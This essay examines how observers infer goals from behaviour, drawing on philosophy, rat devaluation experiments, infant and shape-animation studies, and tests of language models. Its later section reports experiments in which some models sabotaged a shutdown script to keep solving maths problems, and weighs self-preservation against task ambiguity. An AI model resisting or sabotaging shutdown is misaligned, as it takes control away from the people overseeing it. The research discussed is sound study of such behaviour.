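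Davidson and Lewis disagree with Armstrong and Mindermann about the role of charity. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if there were a true pair, which an observer with the wrong assumptions would miss. Davidson thought charity was not optional, because if we couldn't interpret a creature as mostly right, we would have no reason to credit it with beliefs at all. Lewis took his principles to be part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. On their view, if two interpretations satisfy the principles equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

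The more rational an observer assumes people to be, the more of their mistakes he will interpret as things they wanted to do, as with the man who stays at parties until midnight. People also don't fully agree about what is rational. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in Allais's gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

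A simulation shows what an observer needs to check such assumptions. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places, some of which they might wrongly believe were closed. A pedestrian who walks past his favourite café may no longer like coffee, or may think the café is shut. A program learned to estimate both preferences and beliefs from the routes. But it was trained with the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs, and the pedestrians always took nearly the shortest path to their destinations. As Doering and colleagues note, nobody has the true answers for real people. A program that seems to infer their beliefs may only have found something that correlates with them.

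### Moving the lamp and feeding the mouse

An observer may be able to look at how the agent makes its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. He bets confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and be judging his hand by his confidence. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to check that a variable called "Bob's behaviour" tracks Bob's behaviour, and in a brain the variables aren't labelled at all.

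He could also watch what Alice does when she can see Bob's cards. When she knows her hand is better, she will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants Bob to win. This test assumes she is reasonably good at getting what she wants, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's general argument. But under that assumption, changing the situation can distinguish between goals that the original record could not.

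The same approach works for the mouse. The observer puts the lamp on the opposite side from the cheese. In a separate test, he feeds the mouse cheese until it won't eat any more, then puts the lamp and the cheese back together.

| | Lamp moved, first visits | Lamp moved, after many visits | Full of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese and can smell it | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Loses interest in that side |
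| Wants cheese and uses the lamp to find it | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the cheese | Loses interest in that side |
| Turns to light | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the lamp |
| Approaches the smell of cheese from habit | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |

Neither test is enough alone. Moving the lamp doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that follows the smell automatically. Feeding the mouse does, but it doesn't show whether a hungry mouse was relying on the lamp. The second row also shows why a goal alone doesn't predict what an agent will do after a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both an agent's reward and its model of how its world works as things that can only partly be inferred from its behaviour.

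In the feeding test, the observer has to keep the cheese out of reach, perhaps behind a mesh. Otherwise the mouse might eat some during the test, find it unpleasant and stop for that reason, which even a creature of habit might do. A full mouse may also stay away just because it is sleepy. To rule this out, the observer can feed other mice bread until they are full and see whether they still go to the cheese.

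A mouse that keeps going may not be acting from habit either. In *Instrumental Performance Following a Shift in Primary Motivation Depends on Incentive Learning* (1992), Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were no longer hungry. They kept pressing unless they had earlier eaten that food while not hungry. A rat apparently has to learn from experience that food is worth less to it when it isn't hungry, and until then it may be pursuing a goal that it overvalues.

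### Rats that went off their food

Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other kind whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away. They injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rats had eaten the earned kind, and injected the others after they had eaten the free kind. Then the experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

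The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones. All the rats had been ill, so general sickness doesn't explain the difference. None of them had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they couldn't have learned from experience that pressing now produced one. The rats that pressed less behaved as if they knew what the lever produced and no longer wanted it. But they didn't stop altogether, which suggests that something besides the value of the pellets kept them pressing.

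In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams then varied the amount of practice, rewarding some rats for 100 presses and others for 500 before making the pellets unattractive. The rats with less practice cut back, but those with more practice pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets, even though they had learned to avoid the pellets. Psychologists took this as evidence that long practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

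If they are right, a longer and more consistent record of behaviour can be worse evidence of a current goal. The heavily trained rats had pressed for food five times as often as the others, so an observer who counted presses would have been more confident that they were after the food. They may well have been at the beginning, but by the end getting the food no longer seemed to be the reason they pressed.

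An observer can't tell from the number of repetitions alone whether an action has become a habit. In *Choice and Contingency in the Development of Behavioral Autonomy during Instrumental Conditioning* (2010), Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats long training with two levers that produced different foods. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation, while rats with similar training on a single lever did not. Perhaps having to choose between two foods keeps an animal attending to what its actions produce.

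### Five failures with people

In *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (2009), Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty seemed to find the same effect in people. Volunteers pressed buttons for sweets and savoury snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. After one day of training, they pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but after three days of longer training they kept pressing for both.

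Sanne de Wit and colleagues then ran five experiments to try to produce habits through extra training, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). In two, people learned to avoid something unpleasant. In another, they worked for rewards and then had to hold back when a reward had lost its value. The remaining two were attempts to replicate Tricomi's experiment. The researchers found no evidence in any of the five that more training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

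Four laboratories later ran a larger, preregistered test together, which Eva Pool and colleagues reported in *Determining the Effects of Training Duration on the Behavioral Expression of Habitual Control in Humans* (2022). Again, the amount of training had no overall effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with little stress did become more habitual with practice, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs a separate test.

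These failures don't show that people have no habits. Robert Hardwick and colleagues, in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019), had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then changed some of the keys. When people had plenty of time, those who had practised for days did about as well as those who had practised only briefly. When they had to answer in roughly half a second, they often pressed the old key. So people may have a habit but override it when they have time to think. In that case, passing a devaluation test shows that a goal can control the behaviour under the conditions of the test, but not that it did so on an ordinary day when the person was in a hurry.

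### Changing what an action does

Devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth to an agent. An experimenter can instead change how the agent gets the outcome, as Wayne Hershberger did with chicks in *An Approach Through the Looking-Glass* (1986). When a chick walked towards a bowl of food, the bowl moved away twice as fast, and when the chick walked away, the bowl followed it twice as fast. The chicks could eat only by walking away from the food, but they kept running after it. They didn't adjust when running moved the food further away, although running towards food looks like a clear case of goal-directed behaviour and the chicks surely benefited from eating.

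Kenton and colleagues define an agent by this kind of adjustment, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They describe how an investigator could find agents by experiment. He first lists the relevant variables, such as which way the mouse on the ice chooses to go, where it ends up, and whether it gets cheese. Then he changes how one variable depends on another and sees whether the mouse's policy changes. For example, he might make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A mouse that wants the cheese should then learn to choose the side without the cheese.

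The method can also distinguish ends from means, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't do. Suppose the investigator arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If it still adjusts, it cares about the position itself. The answer depends on which variables the investigator has listed, though. If he leaves out hunger, cheese may appear to be the mouse's final goal even if the mouse wants cheese only to stop being hungry.

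The investigator needs a great deal of control. Kenton and colleagues require that:

- he can measure each variable, and also the way it depends on the others;
- he can impose any fixed relation he likes between a variable and its causes;
- the agent can find out about the change before it settles on a policy.

The last requirement usually means that the change must last for many trials. If the ice is different on a single visit and the mouse doesn't know, its failure to adapt is not evidence about its goal. The investigator should compare policies only after the mouse has finished learning, and he would need infinitely many visits to measure a policy exactly.

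Even then, the proof that the method finds the right agents and goals assumes that the agents choose the best policy for their goals. A mouse that wanted to avoid cheese but always took its worst option would also change direction whenever the cheese moved. The experiment would correctly show that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but we could conclude that it wants the cheese, rather than wants to avoid it, only by assuming that it chooses the best policy for its goal.

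### The wasp at the burrow

A failure to adapt can also be easy to exaggerate. A female digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. In one story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She repeats this routine every time the experimenter moves the cricket, up to forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be mindless.

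Fred Keijzer traced the history of the wasp anecdote in *The Sphex Story* (2013). The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the original observation in 1879, reporting a wasp that repeated the routine forty times. But in another colony he found wasps that gave it up after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Later studies, the last from 1985, also gave mixed results. Keijzer concluded that endless repetition was never the standard result, though writers kept presenting it that way.

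Fabre's experiment was reasonable. He moved the cricket whenever the wasp went in alone, which gave her inspections a new effect, and the wasps in the second colony changed their behaviour in response. Even the wasp that repeated her inspection forty times did more than run through fixed movements, since she had to find the cricket and bring it back each time. Her behaviour suggests that the order of the steps was fixed or that she didn't remember the earlier inspections. Either could be true even if she was acting partly to get the cricket to the burrow. People who told the story as proof of mindlessness generalised from the neatest part of the record to wasps in general, which is the same kind of mistake as reading a goal into a lucky run.

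### When the episode is over

Fabre could move the cricket because the wasp was still there. Kenton and colleagues assume that the investigator can run experiments, and leave finding agents from observation alone to later work. But someone who attributes a goal to past behaviour usually has only observations.

The man who looked back on ten years of odd jobs concluded that he had been pursuing a craft. To test this by Kenton and colleagues' method, an investigator would have to go back to, say, the third year, put the repair jobs an hour away and some other work next door, make sure the man knew about the change, and keep everything else the same. Offering him the same choice now would test a different policy, because he has since decided that he is a craftsman. Researchers can restart a computer program, such as a language model, from a saved copy and change what its actions do, but nobody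 can do this with a person.

Sometimes a past event comes close to the missing experiment. Suppose the repair shop near the man's flat closed in the fourth year. If he took a job in the warehouse next door, that is evidence against the craft having been his goal. If he travelled across the city to work at another repair shop, that is evidence for it, provided he knew about the warehouse job and it paid about as well. Letters or plans from the time may also help, because he wrote them before he had a story to fit them into.

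Many past episodes contain nothing that would show which of two goals a person had. Suppose that for ten years the jobs near a man's flat all happened to involve mending things. "He wanted to mend things" and "he took whatever was close" both predict the jobs he took. They differ only in what he would have done if the nearby jobs had been different.

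## How readily do people see goals that are not there?

When a record fits both a goal and a simpler cause, observers often go by their first impressions, and psychologists have found that these tend to favour goals. This is easiest to study with things that certainly have no goals of their own, such as pieces of cardboard.

### A film of moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

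The first group, 34 women, were told only to "write down what happened in the picture". One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. A common story was about a man whose girl arrives with another man.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the movements as human actions and asked them questions about the characters. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two of them still saw human actions, but their stories had much less in common. In one, a man struggles with Fate, and in another, a killer visits a prisoner in his cell. A blow from the large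 triangle in the original film became a blow from the small one in reverse, so the viewers were responding to details of the movement, such as which shape moved first.

Someone who writes that one triangle chased another may be making only the summary claim, that "chased" is a good short description, so 33 out of 34 should not be treated as an error rate. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own list of scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Although the cardboard had no goals, the people moving it did, and they made it move in ways that look like a quarrel. People also don't see goals in just any movement. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* describes a later set of twelve films in which the amount viewers wrote about intentions depended on whether the triangles bounced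 around at random or acted together.

Other films produce the effect too. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 new films with various plots and showed them to 66 people. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, simple shapes can convey rich stories in as little as 13 seconds, and the stories don't have to involve conflict.

### What infants expect

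*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported that babies also interpret moving shapes in terms of goals. The babies repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier and stop beside a larger circle, until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier. Sometimes the small circle made the same jump, and sometimes it went straight to the large one.

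*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that babies of nine and twelve months who had watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle looked longer at the jump than at a straight path once the barrier was gone. If they had simply got used to jumping, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new. They should have looked longer at the jump if they had taken it as a way of reaching the large circle, because it no longer had any point. Other babies, who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier wasn't in its way, showed no such preference.

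Csibra concludes that infants treat an end state as a goal only if the behaviour is an efficient way to reach it, given the obstacles. They can even infer a goal that they never see achieved. In another film, a big ball follows a small one, which slips through a narrow gap while the big ball goes round. When the researchers widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour.

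Gergely and colleagues said that the babies in their study took Dennett's intentional stance. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that the babies had attributed a goal but saw no evidence that they had attributed beliefs or desires. They also doubted that efficiency was essential to attributing a goal, since nobody knew whether babies would attribute one to a ball that jumped higher than necessary or did somersaults on the way. They added that if only rational behaviour could count as goal-directed, no agent could be irrational.

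The first disagreement later narrowed. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "to get to the other side" and "it wanted to be on the other side". By 2003, Csibra thought the first kind of answer could be enough for infants. The question about efficiency matters more for judging behaviour. An observer who attributed goals only to efficient behaviour would miss the goals of clumsy agents, such as Orseau and colleagues' triangle, which takes a roundabout path to a balloon.

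The basic result has held up fairly well. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) compared laboratory and video-call versions of a similar experiment, in which the researchers lowered the barrier instead of removing it. In the laboratory, 20 six-month-olds looked at the needlessly high jump for about 16 seconds and at the efficient one for about 11. Over video calls, 27 babies aged 6 to 13 months looked for about 20 and 14 seconds. One of the researchers had also run the laboratory version, so the two aren't fully independent. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer at a needless detour, a result about 320 times more probable if babies expect efficiency than if they don't.

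Other evidence for the same idea has held up less well. Fourteen-month-olds who saw a woman switch on a light with her forehead usually copied her if her hands were free, but not if she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. Gergely and two colleagues inferred that the babies understood why she had used her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had distracted the babies. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were, they got the opposite of what the original explanation predicts.

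Looking time is also limited because, as *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains, it measures a reaction to something the baby has already seen. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), tested whether 160 two-year-olds would look in advance at the place where someone was about to act. Only about half did, no better than chance. Two of the original researchers took part. Young children may therefore find it easier to notice that an action didn't suit a goal than to use the goal to predict the next action.

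### Judgements in a hurry

Adults may see too much purpose in what people do. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which can describe either an accident or a deliberate act. The half who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts to be intentional than the others did. In another study, some people judged whether the acts in 12 sentences were intentional, while others judged whether they were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional acts than the second. Rosset concluded that people assume by default that an act is intentional and need extra thought to see it as an accident.

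*Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports failing to find the effect of speed. People in that study were also faster and more consistent when they judged acts unintentional, which is hard to explain if people automatically assume intent. Grammar may explain part of Rosset's result. In later experiments, time pressure made people more likely to say that the subject of a sentence had acted intentionally, but less likely to say so of the object. In "He set the house on fire", the man is the subject, so time pressure would favour judging his act intentional.

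Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge unwarranted explanations of nature, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Those given only about three seconds per statement accepted more of these explanations than colleagues who could take their time, though they remained accurate on control statements. Students and other members of the public also accepted more when rushed, and they accepted more overall than the scientists did. In a second study, the scientists did no better than humanities scholars, so a long education seems to help, but training in physical science adds nothing further.

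The scientists' mistake differs somewhat from attributing a goal to a tree, because "so that" can refer to a designer's purpose, to what natural selection favoured, or just to a useful effect, and three seconds is too short to decide which. People who are good at resisting tempting wrong answers in puzzles also tend to accept fewer of these explanations. This fits the idea that purpose comes to mind first, but these people may also just read the statements more carefully.

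### Knowing how it ended

Someone who explains past behaviour usually knows what came of it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. The ending people were given also affected which details of the account they thought mattered. Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated one of his experiments with several hundred people in 2021 and again found that knowing an outcome made it seem more likely.

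These studies concern the probability of events, not goals, but the same process can affect goal attribution. An observer who knows that the mouse reached the cheese can easily remember the steps that led there and forget the pauses and wrong turns. The mouse's behaviour then looks more coherent than it did at the time.

At one point in Heider and Simmel's film, the large triangle enters the house, and every viewer in the first group who gave a reason said that it was going in after the disc. Entering a house doesn't by itself reveal a goal, and Heider and Simmel think the viewers got this one from the next scene, in which the triangle chases the disc around inside.

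Whether a side effect is harmful or helpful can also affect whether people call it intentional. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. The chairman knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Most people (82%) said he harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help", only 23% said the chairman helped it intentionally, although he cared just as little.

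This apparent bias may not be one. In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German propose that people call a result intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. The chairman might have stopped the programme if he had minded about the harm, but it would have gone ahead just the same if he had been keen to help the environment. On this account, the answers are reasonable, but "he did it intentionally" doesn't imply "it was his goal". An observer who infers the second from the first will attribute a goal to the chairman that even the people in Knobe's study need not have attributed to him.

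### How often is the first reading wrong?

These experiments can't show how often observers are wrong in everyday life, because that also depends on how many of the events they see have goals. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer sees a goal in 95% of the events that have one and in 60% of those that don't. If nine events in ten have a goal, as may be true of people at work, about 93% of the events in which he sees a goal will have one. If only one in ten does, as may be true in a forest, the figure falls to about 15%. Experiments with shapes and ambiguous sentences provide evidence only about the second rate, how often people see goals that aren't there, and researchers chose that material because it was lifelike or unclear. The experiments don't settle whether a particular mouse wanted cheese. Even when there was a goal, the observer may have picked the wrong one.

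A habit of seeing too many goals can also be worth having. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that it is better to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder. A hiker should back away whenever

P(bear) × cost of ignoring a bear > P(boulder) × cost of fleeing a boulder

If ignoring a bear is 99 times as bad as fleeing a boulder, the hiker should back away whenever the chance of a bear is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, almost everything she backs away from will be a boulder. But as Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010), this kind of argument supports cautious behaviour, not false beliefs, because the hiker can back away while thinking that the object is probably a boulder.

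Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, emphasise what people gain by looking for a goal when there really is one. Suppose a friend pours your coffee from one cup to another, washes the empty cup in cold water, pours the coffee back and repeats this. It makes no sense until you notice that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. By looking for a goal, you have learned a way to cool coffee. Csibra and Gergely think this kind of learning is especially important for humans, who use many tools and carry out long plans whose early steps bring no immediate reward.

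Wrongly attributing a goal to past behaviour can still do harm. A juror deciding whether a fire was deliberate is in no danger from the defendant's past actions, but if she sees a purpose that wasn't there, an innocent man may go to prison.

### Morgan's canon

Scientists who study animals have long tried to correct for this bias with a rule. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan told them never to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. He had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to put his head through the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He then took about three weeks to learn to do it straight away. Trial and error was enough to explain the skill, although a visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought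 that he understood latches. Tony may well have had the goal of getting out, but there was no need to suppose that he knew how the gate worked.

The canon would favour the explanation that the mouse at the fork turns towards light over the explanation that it wants cheese, even though the ten visits support both equally. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to this kind of preference in *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology* (2005). An observer can credit an animal with an ability it lacks or deny it one it has, and the canon protects only against the first mistake. A lower explanation is also not always simpler, because it may need a separate learned response for each thing the animal does. Sober thought that observers should rely on evidence and not favour either kind of explanation by default.

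The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second mistake "anthropodenial" in *Are We in Denial?* (1997). He described Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, then mingle with the other chimpanzees until the visitors were close enough to spray. De Waal argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably alike too. A shared process only had to evolve once, in a common ancestor, whereas two different processes require an extra evolutionary change. By this measure, it may be simpler to assume that Georgia had a plan.

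The argument depends on close kinship and on the behaviour really being the same, so it helps little with the digger wasp, which storytellers made seem more mindless than Fabre's observations justified. Morgan softened the canon in 1903, adding that it doesn't exclude a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. For Georgia, such evidence might come from testing whether she still fills her mouth when the visitors are behind glass, and for the mouse it would come from moving the lamp.

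## Do the goals attributed to language models hold up under tests?

People are even more inclined to attribute goals to language models than to moving triangles, because the models produce fluent sentences about what they are doing and why. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. It is much easier to experiment on than a chimpanzee, because a researcher can run it a thousand times, change one sentence of its instructions, and run it a thousand times more. Many runs are necessary because the program picks its words partly at random, so a single striking transcript may not be typical of its behaviour.

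### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had models work through a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on, sometimes even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. At face value, this looks like self-preservation.

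Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found a more ordinary explanation, which is that the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, and couldn't do both. In 2025 the two researchers built five versions of a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
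| Told that a shutdown message may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

In the first four versions, a run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. A model that first tried to hand in its answers counted as resisting, so the 93% of runs that failed in the first row were not all sabotage. The last two rows are the most informative, because a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake should have resisted more when it faced replacement, and finishing the maths should have made no difference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results as Gemini in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

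The models also wrote out their reasoning before acting. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as an example of ambiguity, where a question or instruction has several reasonable readings. A model can interpret it differently on different runs, so it may behave inconsistently or seem to disobey without any change in its goals.

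None of this rules out a weak preference for staying switched on. A model that resisted shutdown in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting once. A clear order may also outweigh a mild preference, as when a tired soldier stays awake on guard.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, with less success. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade told the models in one version that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sabotaged the shutdown, and Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found it less effective than theirs, so the exact phrasing matters a great deal. But ambiguity can hardly be the only reason Grok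 4 resisted, since it resisted more when the instruction was clearer. Palisade also found that harder maths problems made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that models resisted because the maths seemed too easy to be the real test.

Palisade favours the explanation that training by reward taught some models to put finishing a task above following instructions. Both groups think the models resisted largely because of the task rather than a drive to survive, so they disagree less than the headlines suggested.

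Resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is still goal-directed behaviour. Staying on is a means to finishing almost any task, so a model could resist in many different situations without valuing its own survival. Researchers can tell these motives apart by checking whether the model still resists after the task ends. A model that stays on only to finish its maths should stop resisting then, as Gemini, o3 and o4-mini did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't run that test on Grok 4.

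### Utilities fitted to forced choices

A much more ambitious claim is that a model has a complete utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

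They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, following a bell curve with variance σ². This gives

P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y, and the two variances add up to 1, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

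Coherence here means that a model's preferences are not circular and that one set of utilities predicts them. Larger models were more coherent, and in the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular. A model that chose by coin toss would average 25%, because two of the eight ways that three comparisons can turn out are circular. The test therefore easily detects random choice, but a model that always picked whichever description came first in the alphabet would pass perfectly.

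Some of the other results are harder to explain by such a trivial rule. The larger models valued a gamble at close to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was about the weighted average for the individual candidates. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

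Such a pattern could come from a model that wants some outcomes more than others, or from one that has learned from human writing which outcomes people consider better and answers accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and they suspect that shared training text is the reason. They still think the models have acquired values in a meaningful sense. Researchers would have to examine what the models do to find out whether these values guide anything besides answers to questions.

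The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N lives there:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. If someone asks the model outright whether it prefers one country's people to another's, the answer may be no.

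An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a slight preference if utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose, to use invented figures, that doubling the number of lives adds 0.1 to the utility, and that naming Japan instead of the United States adds 0.33. Multiplying the number of lives by ten also adds 0.33, so the exchange rate is ten to one. Yet if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose Japan only 63% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. The ratio would be large mainly because the number of lives had so little effect on the utility.

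The model may also have no preference. Graham and colleagues call this indifference and say that, like ambiguity, it may lead even a coherent agent to give conflicting answers. A model that has to name a country, for example, may pick one because of a faint association with the country's name.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the cultural values attributed to language models in surveys belong to the models or come from the survey design. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations. According to Graham and colleagues, when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

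That makes it risky to infer a preference from forced choices, but it doesn't prove that the model was indifferent. Its training may have taught it to say that all lives have equal value, and a prejudiced person who knew the polite answer would also choose the neutral option.

Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar (2026) tested models by changing the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A, with more of whatever made A attractive, to B. As Graham and colleagues report, models at every level of capability often failed this test. Indifference may explain some of the failures, since a model that doesn't care which option it gets might pick A one time and B the next. Even then, the fitted utilities don't measure how much the model wants A.

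Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman (2026) found that the preferences a model states don't predict how it behaves on real tasks. Filip Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on what it is doing at the time. So goals attributed from a model's answers seem to predict its answers to other questions, but not its behaviour on tasks. The burning museum example doesn't test behaviour on tasks, because naming a painting is also answering a question.

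### Eight right answers and one wrong one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study coherence in a different sense, which is whether a model makes the same errors each time. They want to know whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. They ran models many times on the same exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and split the error into two parts:

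error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. Error-incoherence is variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error is scatter.

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of a model's size depended on the experiment. In one family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise with size on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

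Graham and colleagues object to the measure. They invented four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code.

| The nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four right, three giving one wrong answer and two the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

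The model in the first row is right eight times out of nine and gets the maximum score for incoherence. The reason is that, when each answer is a single letter, the measure is roughly

share of answers that differ from the most common one / share of answers that are wrong

If the most common answer is right, these two shares are the same.

A model's score can therefore get worse as the model improves. Suppose a weak model answers ten questions nine times each. It gets five wrong every time, for 45 errors, and gives two stray wrong answers to each of the others, for 10 more. Its score is about 10/55, or 0.18. A stronger model gets the first five right every time and gives only one stray wrong answer to each of the others. It changes its answers half as often, but its score is 5/5, or 1.

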